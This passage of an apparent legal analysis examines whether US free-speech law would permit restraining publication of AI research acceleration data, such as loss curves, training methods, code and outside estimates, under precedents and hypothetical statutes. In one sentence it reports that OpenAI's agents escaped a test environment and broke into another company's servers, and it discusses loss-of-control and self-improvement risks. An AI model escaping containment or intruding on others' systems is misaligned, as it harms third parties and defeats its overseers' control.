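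Methods are more useful, and Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give a rough idea of how much. They took a public model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. The newer recipes made training 3.7 times as efficient over the six years, or about 24% a year on average. At that rate, a developer who missed one year's published recipe improvements would need about 24% more computing power to match one who had them. The result may not hold for the largest models, and a secret method could be worth far more than an average public one. Still, the government could usually prove that a good method helps a rival.

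### The gravity of the harm

Judges would readily accept that a crippling cyberattack or an AI system that nobody could control would be grave. The government could quote Kaplan, who writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because they are unsure how to make AI systems reliably pursue the intended goals.

The relevant harm, though, is the difference publication makes. Publishing a method might bring a hostile laboratory's dangerous system forward by weeks or months. Publishing a measurement would usually make a smaller difference, and suppressing it could increase the same danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold.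 Under a ban on such measurements, legislators and the public might never have learned of this disagreement.

Pachocki made a similar judgment when he released OpenAI's curve, writing that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed the help to competitors. The argument is less persuasive for publishing methods, because outsiders can judge whether a laboratory is moving too fast without knowing how to copy its training run, although safety researchers do sometimes need the technical details.

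### How directly and how soon

A loss curve could contribute to a disaster only after a rival had found improvements of its own, trained a model and then misused it or lost control of it, so it would be very hard to call the harm direct. The link between loss and ability is also uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of advanced AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

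A written method spares a rival the search for improvements, but the rival still needs time to use it. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs last three to four months. A foreign laboratory that applied a new pretraining method at full scale would therefore wait about that long for the finished model, much longer than a submarine would take to attack a troopship.

The government would have its best chance of proving immediate harm if a paper explained how to make existing AI agents far better at running experiments, because a rival could use the method sooner, without training a new large model.

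### Whether the damage would last

Nobody can take back a paper once readers have copied it, but the advantage it gives may fade. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into an index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

Foreign competitors have also stayed fairly close. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. It also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced the open-weight model Kimi K3. scaling01 (2026) reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the model ranked third on a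 widely used independent index and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published.

A publisher could use these figures to argue that a rival would soon have reached the same point anyway. The government could reply that a rival only a few months behind could readily use a new method, and that a few months might decide who controls a self-improving AI system. That reply depends on an untested prediction about self-improvement. The gaps also compare model quality and do not show how competitors caught up, so a particular method could stay secret for much longer than seven months.

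Measurements lose their value faster. Once a laboratory releases a better model, last season's score is mainly of historical interest.

### Whether an order would work

An order barring a company from publishing a chart would leave outsiders free to make their own estimates. In April 2026, seven months before OpenAI released its loss curve, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Epoch's researchers fitted several possible trends to past results and compared how well each predicted data they had held back.

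Kwa based his estimate of researcher productivity on Anthropic's published figure of an eightfold increase in code output. If researchers spent half their time coding and nothing could substitute for their other work, even instant coding could only double their output of code. An eightfold increase suggests that their other work limits output less than that. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions, and a laboratory may also produce more code because it can test more ideas.

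dprkay had Claude redraw METR's partly anonymous graph of Anthropic's models. A sudden jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before fitted the points quite well, and that figure falls within METR's own range. An order that also covered METR's graph would have prevented this exercise, but it would have had to silence an independent evaluator as well as the company.

Outsiders find it much harder to infer methods. gw could explain OpenAI's sudden improvement in general terms from public remarks, but nobody could train a model from that explanation. An order could therefore work well if only one laboratory knew the method.

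It is hard to establish whether others already know the information, because rivals keep their methods secret. The evidence on rediscovery is suggestive at best. OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026, but they have not said whether they found the same ones. There is no reliable public figure for how often AI laboratories rediscover one another's training methods. The government has the burden of proof, so the lack of evidence favours the publisher.

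### Research classification and the draft treaty

Mark and Scher point out that classifying research does not by itself stop anyone from publishing it. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when newspapers obtained them, and the newspapers were restrained only after the government went to court. Mark and Scher accept that using a classification scheme to block publication would be a classic prior restraint, which a court would allow only if it found the danger direct, immediate and irreparable.

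They doubted that this was possible on the evidence available in September 2025. In the *Progressive* case, everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. AI had caused no comparable destruction, and they found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival. The evidence is better now, since OpenAI's agents have escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's servers. But the government would still have to show that a particular publication would lead to something far worse.

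Mark and Scher see more support for restrictions in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, where the Supreme Court upheld a ban on expert help for terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent. They expect a court to apply that precedent more readily to AI-assisted biological weapons than to loss of control. But they use the case to defend licences for releasing models, and the ban did not cover independent speech, such as a paper on a public website. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), a retitled version of the study, appropriately presents the analysis as a starting point for later work.

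The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would go much further. An international body would sort restricted research into controlled work, which governments would monitor, and banned work, which nobody could carry out, teach, publish or otherwise share. The body could revise the categories as the technology changed.

The treaty is meant to stop research that makes the most advanced models more capable or makes the treaty's other limits harder to enforce. Patel and Han's results show why its drafters might worry about such research. Better training data made their small models 12 times as efficient over six years, on top of the 3.7-fold gain from better recipes. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient (12 × 3.7). A limit on computing power set in 2019 would have allowed far more capable models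 by 2025.

The cumulative effect of published methods is a serious reason to restrict them. Hundreds of modest papers might together defeat a limit on chips, even though none of them did measurable harm alone. But an American court would normally examine the particular publication the government wanted to stop, and the government could rarely prove that it would surely cause a disaster. If judges accepted the cumulative argument instead, they could justify suppressing almost any useful paper in the field.

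Ratifying the treaty would not remove the First Amendment problem. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on signs critical of foreign governments near their embassies in Washington, and repeated that an agreement with another country cannot free Congress from the Constitution. Congress would have more freedom to limit large training runs or chip sales, because those rules need not control what anyone says. Officials enforcing the treaty would probably want more published measurements of progress to help them detect secret acceleration.

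### Weighing gravity by probability

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much the result depends on one uncertain guess. Suppose a possible AI disaster would kill 10 million people, and the government wants to stop either a company's chart or a methods paper.

| Invented input | Chart | Methods paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival changes its plans after reading | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that the change brings forward a dangerous system | 5% | 40% |
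| Chance that its earlier arrival causes a disaster that would not otherwise happen | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that an order prevents this | 20% | 60% |

Multiplying the four chances by 10 million gives the expected number of lives that an order would save:

Chart: 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.20 × 10,000,000 = 10 lives

Methods paper: 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.001 × 0.60 × 10,000,000 = 1,200 lives

Now suppose secrecy also raises the probability of the same disaster by two in a million, because officials and the public notice the danger later. That adds 20 expected deaths. The order against the chart would then do more harm than good, while the order against the paper would prevent many more deaths than it caused.

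Doubling the disaster's death toll would double both the lives saved and the lives lost, so the size of the disaster does not decide either comparison. The most uncertain input is the chance that the earlier arrival of a dangerous system causes an additional disaster. If that chance were 1% instead of 0.1%, the order against the chart would save 100 lives and look worthwhile. If it were one in 100,000, the order against the paper would save only 12 and look harmful. Nobody has measured this chance, and a secretary of defense has no obvious way to estimate it better than an AI researcher.

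On the original numbers, a judge who wanted only to minimise expected deaths would block the paper's publication, but Justice Potter Stewart's 1971 standard would require the judge to allow it, because the chance that it would cause a disaster is only 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.001, or one in 5,000. Minimising expected deaths also gives no value to free speech beyond its effect on safety, whereas the First Amendment protects true speech even when its benefits cannot be counted.

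### A ban on publishing any measure of speed-up

Suppose Congress made it a crime to publish "any measure of the extent to which artificial intelligence speeds up artificial intelligence research". A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if officials can enforce it as they please. Courts apply this rule more strictly to laws that restrict speech.

The ban becomes unclear when applied to a real publication. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated how much faster OpenAI's loss was falling, but did not establish how much of the change AI had caused. gw thinks ordinary human research explains most of it. Whether the calculation was a crime might therefore depend on what caused the change, which the three could not have known when they published.

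A court can also strike down a whole law as too broad if it restricts a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate uses. The ban would cover Google DeepMind's finding of no significant overall acceleration, which would probably not encourage a rival to copy DeepMind's approach. It would also cover a programmer's blog post about how much time Claude saved her and a critic's evidence that a company had exaggerated its progress.

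The government would have obvious milder alternatives. It could restrict only dangerous methods, or ask companies to follow the arrangement between Anthropic and METR, in which METR published its conclusions and withheld sensitive details. A court would almost certainly strike down the ban.

### A ban on listed methods

A second draft might forbid anyone to publish a method that is on an official list and could produce a model scoring above a stated threshold on a dangerous-capability test. This version is much better because researchers could consult the list and the government could limit it to serious threats. Mark and Scher suggest that regulators use OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as templates. They also cite *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Supreme Court upheld a speech restriction and said that a narrowly tailored rule need not be perfectly tailored.

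The capability threshold is imprecise because the same technique might produce a harmless model on a university's computers and a dangerous one in a large data centre. Congress could define the threshold by what a technique would achieve with a stated amount of computing power, but a researcher without that much computing power couldn't test whether the law applied to her own paper.

The list would also be difficult to write. A detailed public list would show rivals which methods work, and authors could not obey a secret one. A list of model designs and training algorithms would miss the improvements in data that mattered most in Patel and Han's experiments, but adding "data selection" would cover a great deal of harmless research. Some valuable methods can also be described very briefly. Raschka mentions deciding how much code to include in the training data, and the answer could be a single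 percentage.

Updating the list could take too long. According to Mark and Scher, a significant federal rule may spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment and another 90 days in final review. That is 210 to 240 days, or about seven to eight months, not counting the time needed to draft the rule. Epoch AI found an average Chinese lag of seven months, so a competitor could catch up while officials were still adding a method to the list. Congress could shorten the process, as Mark and Scher recommend, but faster decisions would leave less time to check whether an entry was justified.

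A court would probably strike down a ban on publishing a long list of general techniques. It might uphold a penalty for publishing a specific method that nobody else had published, if strong evidence showed that the method would help a hostile actor cause severe harm and that controls on chips or model weights would not prevent that harm. An injunction against publication would need even stronger evidence. Congress should exempt methods that are already public and let authors describe a result if they omit the few details needed to reproduce it.

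### A 60-day delay for review

A third draft might require authors to submit all research acceleration information to an agency and wait 60 days before publishing. The waiting period would be a prior restraint, even though it would suppress nothing permanently and would give officials time to warn people who might be at risk. It would also apply to every author, including those whose work nobody considered dangerous.

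The 60-day delay would have turned a two-day exchange about OpenAI's loss curve into a four-month one. If OpenAI had submitted the curve on November 22, 2026, it could have published on January 21, 2027. METR took two days to analyse the published figures, so it could have submitted its calculation on January 23 and published on March 24. Readers would have been discussing outdated numbers, because at the faster rate in METR's calculation, OpenAI's loss falls by about 0.026 in 60 days, more than it fell in a year at the earlier rate.

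The draft is also vague and broad because it relies on the general category of research acceleration information. Officials could let the full 60 days pass without giving a reason or asking a judge to act. That would violate the procedural safeguards courts require for licensing speech, and a court would probably strike down the rule.

Congress could improve the draft by limiting it to specified, unpublished methods and letting authors publish after a few days unless the government sued. That version might survive a First Amendment challenge if it covered an unusually dangerous class of methods. The government would still have to explain why every author writing about those methods should give notice, and why voluntary warnings, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic gave before announcing their cryptographic discoveries, were not enough.

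### Five publications compared

The likely results below assume that the information is true and privately generated, and that the author is in the United States. For a former employee, the strongest control is usually a legal claim by the company rather than a government order.

| Publication | Strongest available control | Test | Likely result | Fact that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
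| A company's chart of its falling loss | An injunction under a new statute | The heavy presumption against prior restraint, and strict scrutiny | The company wins | The chart reveals secret government test results or enough detail to reproduce a method |
| A paper explaining a new training method | An injunction against that paper under a narrow statute | Proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage, and strict scrutiny | The author probably wins | Strong evidence that the method is unknown elsewhere and would let a hostile actor do severe harm within weeks |
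| Training code | An export licence for private delivery abroad, or a statute aimed at what the code does | Probably intermediate scrutiny if the rule targets the code's function | The government probably wins over private delivery to a foreign customer, but the author has a good case for posting a short script with a paper | Evidence that people mainly read the code to study the method, or mainly run it to cause a specific harm |
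| An outside estimate from public data | An injunction or prosecution under a new statute | The heavy presumption for an injunction, and strict scrutiny for a penalty | The researcher wins | The researcher used confidential data after promising secrecy |
| A former employee's account | The company's contract or trade secret claim | Ordinary contract and trade secret law, with a limited role for the First Amendment | The company probably wins over specific secrets, but not over her general experience | The government required the secrecy clause, a whistleblower law protects the disclosure, or she owes an agency prepublication review, as in *Snepp* |
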